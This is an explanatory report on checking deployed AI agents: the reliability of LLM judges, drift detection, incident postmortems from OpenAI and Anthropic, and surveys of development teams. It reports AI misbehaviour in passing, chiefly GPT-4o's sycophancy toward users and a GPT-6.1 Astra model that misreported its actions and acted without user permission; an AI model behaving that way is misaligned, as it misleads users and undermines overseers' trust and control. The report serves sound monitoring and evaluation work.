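Each judge answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent made something up, took the wrong action or skipped a required step. All the judges use the same stored facts about the business. Explicit rules then combine their answers into an outcome. A conversation has a model fault if any of the relevant judges found one, while "missing business data only" means that data was missing and there was no model fault. Engineers can change these rules without changing the judges, but doing so can change the reported failure rate even if the agent behaves as before.

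People check the system in several stages. For each sampled conversation, a reviewer assigns a label without seeing the judge's. If the two agree, that label is final. Otherwise, a more experienced reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. A disagreement may mean the reviewer made a mistake, the guidelines were unclear or the judge needs work, so Meta doesn't assume in advance which side was wrong.

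The table gives the NDR at each reported audit of live traffic.

| Audit | Model faults | Missing business data |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison at the last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, a four-point rise in model faults would have barely changed the measured fault rate. Yet the metrics for the individual judges had looked acceptable, and people working alongside the judges had compensated for the errors. Combined verdicts can be unreliable even when each judge looks acceptable, because false alarms add up. If eight judges each wrongly flag 5% of good conversations independently, a rule that counts any flag as a fault will wrongly flag 34% of them. A team therefore needs to audit the final verdict as well as the individual judges.

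By the last audit, the judges scored close to the human comparison on model faults and above it on missing data, where the work is mostly checking a conversation against stored facts. The comparison scores may not be purely human, because the paper labels them "human co-pilot" and elsewhere uses "co-pilot" for people and judges working together. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the differences.

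A separate comparison measured how accurately the automated judge, people, and the combined process determined whether the agent had completed the customer's task. For one agent, the judge was right 75.6% of the time, people 67.9%, and the combined process 82.1%. For another, the judge and people each scored 75.0%, and the combined process 81.7%. Again there are no uncertainty intervals, but the results suggest that people and judges make partly different mistakes.

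The improvement levelled off. Luo and Gao tracked the NDR continuously for four and a half months for one agent in one locale. At first, the judge's NDR rose by 0.55 on model faults and 0.17 on missing data, while human reviewers improved by 0.11 to 0.16. Over the next ten weeks, nearly every measure was flat, but the judge lost 0.07 on missing data, about two-fifths of its gain. After that, the reviewers' labels never disagreed with the audit labels, which Luo and Gao treat as a breakdown in the measurement and not as perfect human performance.

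The researchers are also cautious about causes, because Meta changed the guidelines, the judges, the reviewers' training and the audit samples during the study, and there was no control group. Experts revised some of the reference labels, and all the data come from one company. The study provides good evidence that a judge system can run while being nearly useless without its owners knowing, but weaker evidence about which remedy helped.

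### Findings that never reach an alert

A judge can also describe a fault correctly without anyone acting on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands, using 100 generated conversations, many of them deliberately difficult. The release gate flagged none of the conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects, such as items missing from the cart or orders the agent placed without clear confirmation.

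The cause was mostly how the company had connected the parts. The gate blocked a release only if the agent crashed, failed to respond or broke a fixed rule, so the judge's quality scores had no effect. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the cart. The judge had no category for either, and it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

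Connecting the notes directly to the gate would probably have caused a different problem, false alarms, because the judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's notes, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Only eight conversations were flagged by both, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed.

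Human labels therefore need checking too. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a retailer's system that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day, with 12,980 human labels for comparison. Only one person labelled each record, so there is no way to measure how often the annotators would have disagreed. In some narrow tasks, the judge may even be the better annotator. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports an expert's audit of summaries of 522 customer-support cases. An LLM judge matched the expert more closely than ordinary annotators did on almost every measure, and it worked about 15 times faster.

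### Why the judge needs new audits

Correcting for a judge's errors works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the shop's true failure rate remains at 10%, but the judge's provider updates the model and its FPR rises from 15% to 18%. The measured failure rate then rises from 20.5% to 23.2%. A team that still used the old error rates would conclude that failures had risen to almost 15%, and might needlessly roll back a version of the agent.

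*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can also lose its agreement with people because the conversations change. A judge that the shop tuned on conversations about kettles and toasters may misjudge what counts as damage to a sofa. Luo and Gao recommend measuring the NDR again after any change to the product, traffic, guidelines, reference labels, judge prompt or underlying model.

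*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the agent or the judge has changed. The team keeps a fixed set of human-labeled examples, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge rescore them. Changes in the agent can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. The method uses e-values to monitor live traffic and anchors separately, with an alarm for each. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the traffic alarm or within a set number of items after it.

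Li tested this on two datasets of scored texts. On the first, the method identified an update from one Gemini version to another as a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. The method cost 64% as much as scoring every item with an expensive judge, because a cheap judge scored everything and the expensive one scored only a sample. A less sensitive version cost 21% as much as scoring every item with the expensive judge.

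However, anchors don't reveal errors on new kinds of requests. If all the anchors are about kettles, the judge can score them exactly as before while wrongly scoring every request about sofas, so the team also needs fresh human labels from current traffic.

Netflix collects such labels every week for judges that check short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, weighted toward newer titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides the correct label. The judge and the raters are all scored against these labels, and an alert goes off if the judge's score on any measure falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters score 0.93, 0.90 and 0.84, the judge can score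 as low as about 0.80 without an alert. The threshold drops in weeks when the examples are hard for everyone, but it also drops when the raters' scores vary more, so a worse judge can then go unnoticed.

In a five-week trial with tens of millions of users, the judge never fell below the limit, so the trial didn't test whether the planned response of retuning the judge and having people approve the result works in live use. Reviewers' weekly reading still found explanations that passed every required check but were confusing, and poor comparisons between stand-up specials from different cultures. Such problems call for new guidelines, and a score that measures agreement with the existing ones may not reveal them.

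For the refund agent, a weekly audit on this scale would mean 900 readings, or 45 hours at three minutes each. A smaller audit leaves a lot of uncertainty because failures are rare. A random sample of 200 conversations would contain only about 20 failures. If the judge's NDR in the sample were 0.55, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.34 to 0.76. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take about 860 conversations. The shop could run an audit of that size after major changes and rely on anchors and a small weekly sample in between.

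Part of the uncertainty comes from the judge's inconsistency. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that at Airbnb, the same judge's score moved by about 1% between runs on identical data, while the improvements the company wanted to detect were 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each score and reuses it when the same output comes up again. This makes comparisons repeatable and cheaper, but it repeats any scoring errors. If the judge is silently updated, a comparison could also mix stored scores from the old version with new scores from the updated one.

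### Nubank's agents and the speed of release

Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that better measurement could make releases faster, because a team that trusts its automated judges needs fewer slow trials with customers. They base this on five agents at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users.

Three analysts labelled conversations from an agent that handles late or missing bank cards, answering questions such as whether the agent had collected a complete address. Software then rewrote the automated judges' prompts so that their answers would better match the analysts' labels. Accuracy rose from 58% to 73% on one question, from 78% to 82% on another, and from 69% to 89% on the address question. Always giving the more common answer to the address question would have scored 78%, and that test set had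 only about 27 conversations, so the final judge got about three more right than this rule would have.

Nubank's test sets for three of the four judges with reported accuracy were split almost evenly between passes and failures. In such a set, the NDR is roughly 2 × accuracy − 1, or about 0.46 to 0.64 for these three judges. That is similar to the result of Meta's last audit, although Meta measured live traffic and Nubank used prepared test sets. After the rewrite, different models acting as judge agreed with each other much more often, which suggests that the instructions were clear but does not show that the shared verdicts were correct.

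The team used the judges to discard weak versions of the agent, then launched the promising ones to 1% of traffic before releasing them more widely. Customer satisfaction was 37 percentage points higher than with an older agent that could only look up articles or pass customers to staff, and the share of customers who needed no human help was 29 points higher. Much of this improvement probably came from the new agent's tools, which let it do things like order a replacement card.

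Among versions of the card agent, those with fewer judged failures also did better with customers. DoorDash similarly reports that a 90% reduction in invented answers in simulation carried over to its live support chatbot. But the size of the drop in judged failures is a poor predictor of the size of the benefit. The best card-agent versions cut judged failures by 20 to 25 points, while Nubank's debt agent cut them by only 3.5 points but gained more in satisfaction (40 points) than the card agent did.

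Gupta and colleagues write that their process substantially accelerated development, but they give no release times before or after. Three other accounts include figures.

| Source | What became faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Updating models that suggest replies to Airbnb's support staff | Three months | Weeks |
| Saberidokht | Fixing one fault in an Airbnb model | Weeks | Same day |
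| Chaitanya and Gundakaram | Writing and testing an agent's prompt at Yellow.ai | 2.1 days (median) | 27 minutes (median) |

The most detailed of these studies is Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025). Forty support workers at Airbnb each labelled suggested replies in about 11 cases a day while serving customers, and they stayed about as productive as colleagues who didn't label. The company had previously collected labels separately, partly in spreadsheets. A person still chose what to send customers, so a bad update carried less risk than it would for an agent that pays refunds by itself.

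None of these figures isolates the effect of monitoring. Airbnb's same-day fixes also depend on training a small add-on to the model in under an hour, and Yellow.ai's saving came mostly from generating and running tests automatically. The accounts show that checking at these companies can be much faster than before, but they don't show that a team with live monitoring releases sooner than a similar team without it.

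Nubank's scale also makes its approach hard to copy. If the shop sent 1% of its traffic to a new version, that version would handle only 20 conversations a day. Even with perfect labels, the team would need about two weeks to notice that the success rate had fallen from 95% to 90%. Sending the new version 10% of traffic would cut that to a day or two, but would expose ten times as many customers to any fault each day.

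## Incident reports: faults that release tests missed

Anthropic and OpenAI have far more traffic, staff and test data than a development shop, but both have released changes that made their products worse for days or weeks. Their published accounts describe which checks a fault passed, who noticed it and how long the company took to find the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to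 limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. By then, many users had reported the problem, including cases where ChatGPT supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Its tests on fixed datasets generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares them with everyone else. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no hands-on tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' vague unease and released the new version.

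The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and this update had added the same kind of ratings as a training reward. A model trained to earn good ratings is likely to earn them in a test, whether or not its answers are better. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

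Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception, even when A/B test results look good. It promised to announce small updates too, because it had expected this one to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

Another training reward caused a fault that developed much more slowly. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, which didn't seem alarming. Months later, with GPT-5.4, the word became even more common. OpenAI's usual evaluations had given no warning, but splitting traffic by personality traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's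 responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that training for that personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to ordinary conversations. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the source, and it picked up the same habit. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a tendency to be too generous with refunds could presumably build up over several versions in the same way.

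### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software and servers that ran the company's models. The company had not retrained the models.

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer texts. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers, for example by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text. At about the same time, a change to how the models select tokens introduced a third fault. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests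 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints had become frequent and persistent. It reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September and released a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the routing error began. The routing fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own products and Google's cloud platform, and longer to reach Amazon's.

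A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes the average success rate. Suppose correctly routed requests succeed 95% of the time and misrouted ones 75%. With 0.8% misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. A team would need about 295,000 runs from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, by the formula used earlier to compare two versions. With 16% misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 940 runs from each period would be enough.

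The fault was much more visible to some users than an average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One person could get a series of bad answers while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group, and it gives several reasons why these missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed after a corrupted step. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. Privacy controls protected users but limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had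 not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

The token-selection fault was particularly hard to reproduce. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts 32-bit numbers, so they could give different answers for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4,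 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Customers initially heard about only part of this. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic reported that some Opus 4.1 requests got worse answers for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August. Those dates match the output corruption, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The routing error became much more common on 29 August, the day after the period in the notice ended.

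Anthropic responded by adding a test for unexpected characters and developing evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That would help with a fault like the routing error, because a test sent straight to a healthy server never passes through the faulty routing.

### Codex, September 2025 to January 2026

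Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. Neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics showed a problem, but OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to work on the complaints full-time for a week (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

They found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. More sessions were using compaction, in which the agent summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and accuracy fell with each compaction in a session. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer.

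The engineers spent much of their time ruling out possible causes. They reviewed more than 100 code changes to one interface and found two extra newline characters in the requests, which turned out not to matter. They tested two months of prompt changes and found no harm from them. They also removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on or off for some users, and sorted through more than 100 user reports a day. A small company would struggle to investigate on that scale.

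Even so, the investigation missed at least one fault. Fitch, an outside developer, traces it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security change that first shipped on 1 October 2025. After this change, programs started by Codex could receive different environment variables (system settings that programs rely on) from those in the user's shell. The fault was still in place when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. According to Fitch, the fault gave no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds and on certain set-ups. A developer testing an ordinary development build would therefore not have seen it.

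### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next Anthropic incident came from the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, reports that the company had made three separate changes whose combined effects looked like a general decline in quality.

The first was a deliberate trade-off. Claude Code has an "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons. At high effort it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. It had misjudged how much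 users would mind the drop in quality, and no release gate could have measured that.

The second change, on 26 March, had a bug. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of how much losing reasoning can matter. GPT-5.6's score on a set of puzzle games tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and enabled compaction, though the gain reflects both settings together.

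The bug went undetected through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within minutes would never reach the faulty code. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

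The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the instruction went live on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

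Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how uncertain the 3% is. With enough evaluations, at least one will usually show a drop by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 independent runs per version, so a smaller suite could easily have missed it for weeks.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, which customers use to call the models directly, so the endpoint tests described earlier would not have detected the faults. But the faults did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. If a shop had built its refund agent with the kit, the agent could have become worse even though the model and the shop's own code stayed the same.

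Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and more of its staff use the exact public build. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

### Later reports from 2026

Reports from the second half of 2026 contain less detail. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Within nine days, the head of Codex announced that his team had worked with some of the users who complained about Astra's quality, and had confirmed and fixed several defects behind the complaints (Sina, 2026, *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置*). In July he had announced changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol use less of customers' allowances, and said the exact impact had yet to be quantified (quoted in Willison, 2026). A user who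 saw worse results that week could have suspected those changes, but would have had no description of what had changed.

Faults that make requests fail are much easier to find, because software can count failed requests automatically, whereas a request that returns a bad answer is counted as successful. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) covers an incident on 27 November. The company posted at 10:34 UTC that it had identified the cause of an unusual number of failed requests, and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix. The notice doesn't give the time the errors began, but the contrast with a 30-day routing error is still large.

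Companies that deploy agents built on other firms' models seem to publish very little about those agents' faults. The nearest example is *Agent Application Template Impacted After Moderations Library Upgrade* (2026), a notice from DataRobot, which sells a platform for building agents. In February an update to a software library broke the company's template for new agents, and DataRobot released a new version 74 minutes after posting the problem. The two-sentence notice doesn't mention who noticed the fault or what testing preceded the update. Companies that build on another firm's model may also be unable to write a full account of a fault, because they can't inspect the provider's servers.

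### Users as the first alarm

The table compares the faults with known start dates. Most accounts don't give a detection date, so entries marked "at most" give the time until the company fixed or reversed the change.

| Fault | Type of change | Traffic affected | Days to detection | First source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Model | All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | 3 | User feedback and internal signals |
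| Claude routing error | Serving | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | At most 30 | Users |
| Claude corrupted output | Serving | Not stated | At most 8 | Investigation after complaints |
| Claude token selection | Serving | Not stated | At most 10 for Haiku 3.5 | Investigation after complaints |
| Codex environment variables | Harness | Certain set-ups | 99 | Outside developer |
| Claude Code effort setting | Harness | Most users | Soon after release, reversed after 34 | Users |
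| Claude Code deleted reasoning | Harness | Sessions idle for over an hour | At most 15 | Users |
| Claude Code length instruction | Harness | Sessions on three models | At most 4 | Broader evaluations after complaints |

Complaints led to nearly all of these discoveries, but they are a poor way to detect small faults. Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some users say the program hangs, some ask whether there is an outage, and some say its work has got worse. An engineer can't tell from such a thread how many faults there are.

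Suppose the shop's 2,000 daily refund conversations normally bring 40 bad ratings, give or take about six. If a fault affects 0.8% of conversations and one in ten of those customers leaves a bad rating, it adds one or two bad ratings a day, which nobody would notice. If the fault affected 16% of conversations, it would add 32, and the shop would probably notice on the first day. Similarly, at Anthropic in August 2025, complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones until the routing error grew.

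Complaints also depend on what users dislike. The people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model.

Better records make each complaint more useful. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could link a report to the conversation and the hardware that had handled it. The shop could similarly add a "this is wrong" button that saves the trace. The button would take little work to build, but somebody would still have to read the reports.

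### Why the checks failed together

In most of these incidents, several changes were live at once and reached different users at different times. In both of its accounts, Anthropic says the result looked like inconsistent degradation with no single cause. Careful release methods can add to this confusion. A feature flag lets a team try a change on a few users first, but ten independent flags allow 1,024 different set-ups, and OpenAI removed more than 60 flags during its Codex investigation. A team can trace a fault to its cause more easily if it gives each change its own observation period, but it will release fewer changes.

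Averages over all traffic also hid faults that were severe for a few people. The investigators made progress when they looked at smaller groups, such as one personality setting, one type of hardware, or sessions that had been idle. For the refund agent, these groups might be orders with several items, customers writing in a second language, or conversations that resume the next day. However, each group needs enough cases of its own and adds another chance of a false alarm.

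Staff use was an unreliable check because employees often had a different version from the public. OpenAI moved all its employees to the public set-up of Codex in October 2025, and six months later Anthropic promised a partial move. Staff use works better when the fault is common and visible. OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins immediately when they began testing it in Codex.

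### Faults that never appear in a report

Incident reports can't show how often faults occur, because neither company says how many changes it released without trouble over the same period. The companies also choose which incidents to describe, and public anger probably influences that choice. A fault that annoyed thousands of programmers is more likely to get a detailed account than one that slightly worsened refund decisions at a few shops. Faults that nobody noticed are missing from the reports, and the Codex environment fault would have gone unnoticed for longer if Fitch had not tracked it down.

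Faults that a release gate stops also mostly stay out of public view, so gates look less effective than they are. One exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 it would not release because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but had regressed in two areas: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission.

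In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. About seventeen months later, deception was one of its two reasons for cancelling a release. That is consistent with the promise it made after the GPT-4o update, but one publicised case doesn't show how many other versions OpenAI has blocked or how many of those would have been harmless. The decision also had a drawback that a fault report would not record, because users waiting for a less lazy model did not get this one in October as planned.

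## Surveys, interviews and delivery data: what testing costs development teams

Incident reports show what can happen when checks miss a fault, but they rarely include what the checks cost day to day. To learn this, researchers have mostly asked the people who build agents. Conventional software teams are a second source of evidence because they have tracked the speed and reliability of their releases for over a decade.

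### Who answered

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of agent builders, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or a final pilot. They also ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about deployed agents. Every question was optional, so some findings are based on far fewer answers.

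| Finding | Answers | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output (survey) | 31 | 74% | 57–86% |
| An LLM judge checks it (survey) | 31 | 52% | 35–68% |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in (survey) | 60 | 68% | 56–79% |
| The team has no benchmark set (interviews) | 20 | 75% | 53–89% |

The intervals reflect only the number of answers and assume a random sample, but this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, agent events and an online course, and some companies' policies kept their teams from taking part. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams worked at late-stage or mature organizations. The study also covers only agents that reached users, so it leaves out any team that gave up because it couldn't test its agent. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence of how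 teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The NIST workshops are a less rigorous source. Rao and colleagues list 33 attendees from federal agencies at one workshop, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at the largest. These add up to 216, but the same document gives a total of "over 250" without explaining the difference. At the largest workshop, where people could choose more than one role, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms. NIST did not record the sessions. Two reviewers sorted notes, chat messages and shared documents into themes, which show that somebody raised a problem but don't measure how many teams have it.

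### Waiting

Neither study measured how long a finished change to an agent waits for its tests. Two of the teams interviewed, one automating insurance claims and the other diagnosing outages, spent months collecting and labelling data for a test set. The insurance agent's developers are also slow to learn of some mistakes in its live decisions, which they discover only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

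NIST's attendees said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases while making sure, before using each new feature, that they could monitor it and that it complied with policy. One attendee complained that months can pass before an organization approves a field study or a new employee can start. Rao and colleagues classify this as an administrative burden, but it is a delay to monitoring research caused by other rules, so it doesn't show that monitoring delays a product.

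The best-known evidence for conventional software comes from DORA, a research programme that has belonged to Google since 2018. It surveyed software teams every year from 2014 to 2025 (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). Its main measures are how often a team releases, how long a change takes to go live, what share of changes fail, and how quickly the team recovers. In DORA's 2019 report, respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

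If the approvals caused the slowness, these companies were waiting longer and getting no extra safety. But a survey can't establish that the approvals were the cause. A company may set up an approval board because its releases keep failing, in which case poor performance causes the approvals. A bank may also be slow because its software is old and fragile, and require approvals because its regulators are strict. Google Cloud encourages teams to treat DORA's findings as hypotheses and try to replicate them in their own setting.

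The 2019 finding also concerns people outside the team who approve changes, often without having worked on them. It provides little evidence about overnight regression suites, which are a different kind of check.

### Reviewers' labour

The 74% figure for human checking covers several activities, some of which may add little work. Pan and colleagues count domain experts who judge test answers during development, as well as operators and end users who check the agent's output in daily use. They also count an engineer who reads an agent's suggested repair and then carries it out, though that engineer might have had to diagnose the fault anyway. They didn't ask respondents how many hours any of this takes.

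Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people check some of the output. Typically, the judge rated its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence ones, and the team checked a random sample of the rest. One team used no automated evaluation and adjusted each client's agent by hand in response to feedback.

Such work needs people who know both the task and the technology, and NIST's attendees said they had difficulty hiring them or training existing staff. One warned that an organization without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". A count of reviewers' hours wouldn't show the effects of this shortage, because it includes only the work that was done.

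More recent surveys mostly ask about AI tools for writing code. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers Atlassian's annual survey of developers. The share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. A DORA post from March 2026 lists "heavy verification overhead" among the hidden costs of AI coding.

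These results suggest that checking can use up much of the time AI saves. But they concern code that a developer reviews before release, not the monitoring of an agent already serving customers. The drop from 68% to 26% could also reflect a different mix of respondents or higher expectations.

### Computing bills

The two main sources seem to disagree about costs. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues said that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the experts their agents assist, such as medical staff and senior engineers. These teams therefore used the most capable models they could get. NIST's attendees spoke of the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", particularly for agents that work on long tasks. One attendee said that monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical, or companies must accept paying more for it.

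Both can be right, because the interviewed teams were talking about operating an agent, whereas a test suite adds repeated runs that serve no customer. Their agents also do work that is expensive when people do it. A few dollars of model calls is little compared with the cost of an hour of a senior engineer's time, but it would be a lot to spend on a three-minute refund conversation. However, one of the 20 teams had a very high volume of requests and trained its own model, which it ran on the company's existing chips, because a hosted model would have cost too much.

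The full comparison of two model versions for the refund agent, calculated earlier, costs between $830 and $3,320. A shop could probably afford that a few times a year but not every day. Neither study reports what share of an agent's budget goes to testing, so it is hard to say whether real teams spend more or less than this.

Development teams may have to accept a worse agent in order to monitor it. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers will have to pay a "monitorability tax" by deploying slightly weaker models or spending more on each answer so that they can still follow what an agent is doing.

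### False alarms and approval fatigue

Neither study counted false alarms. The best evidence on how people respond to constant interruptions comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. These prompts aren't exactly alarms, but they also interrupt people's work, usually over something harmless. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

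According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were fine. Plans also invite disagreement over matters of taste, while most commands don't.

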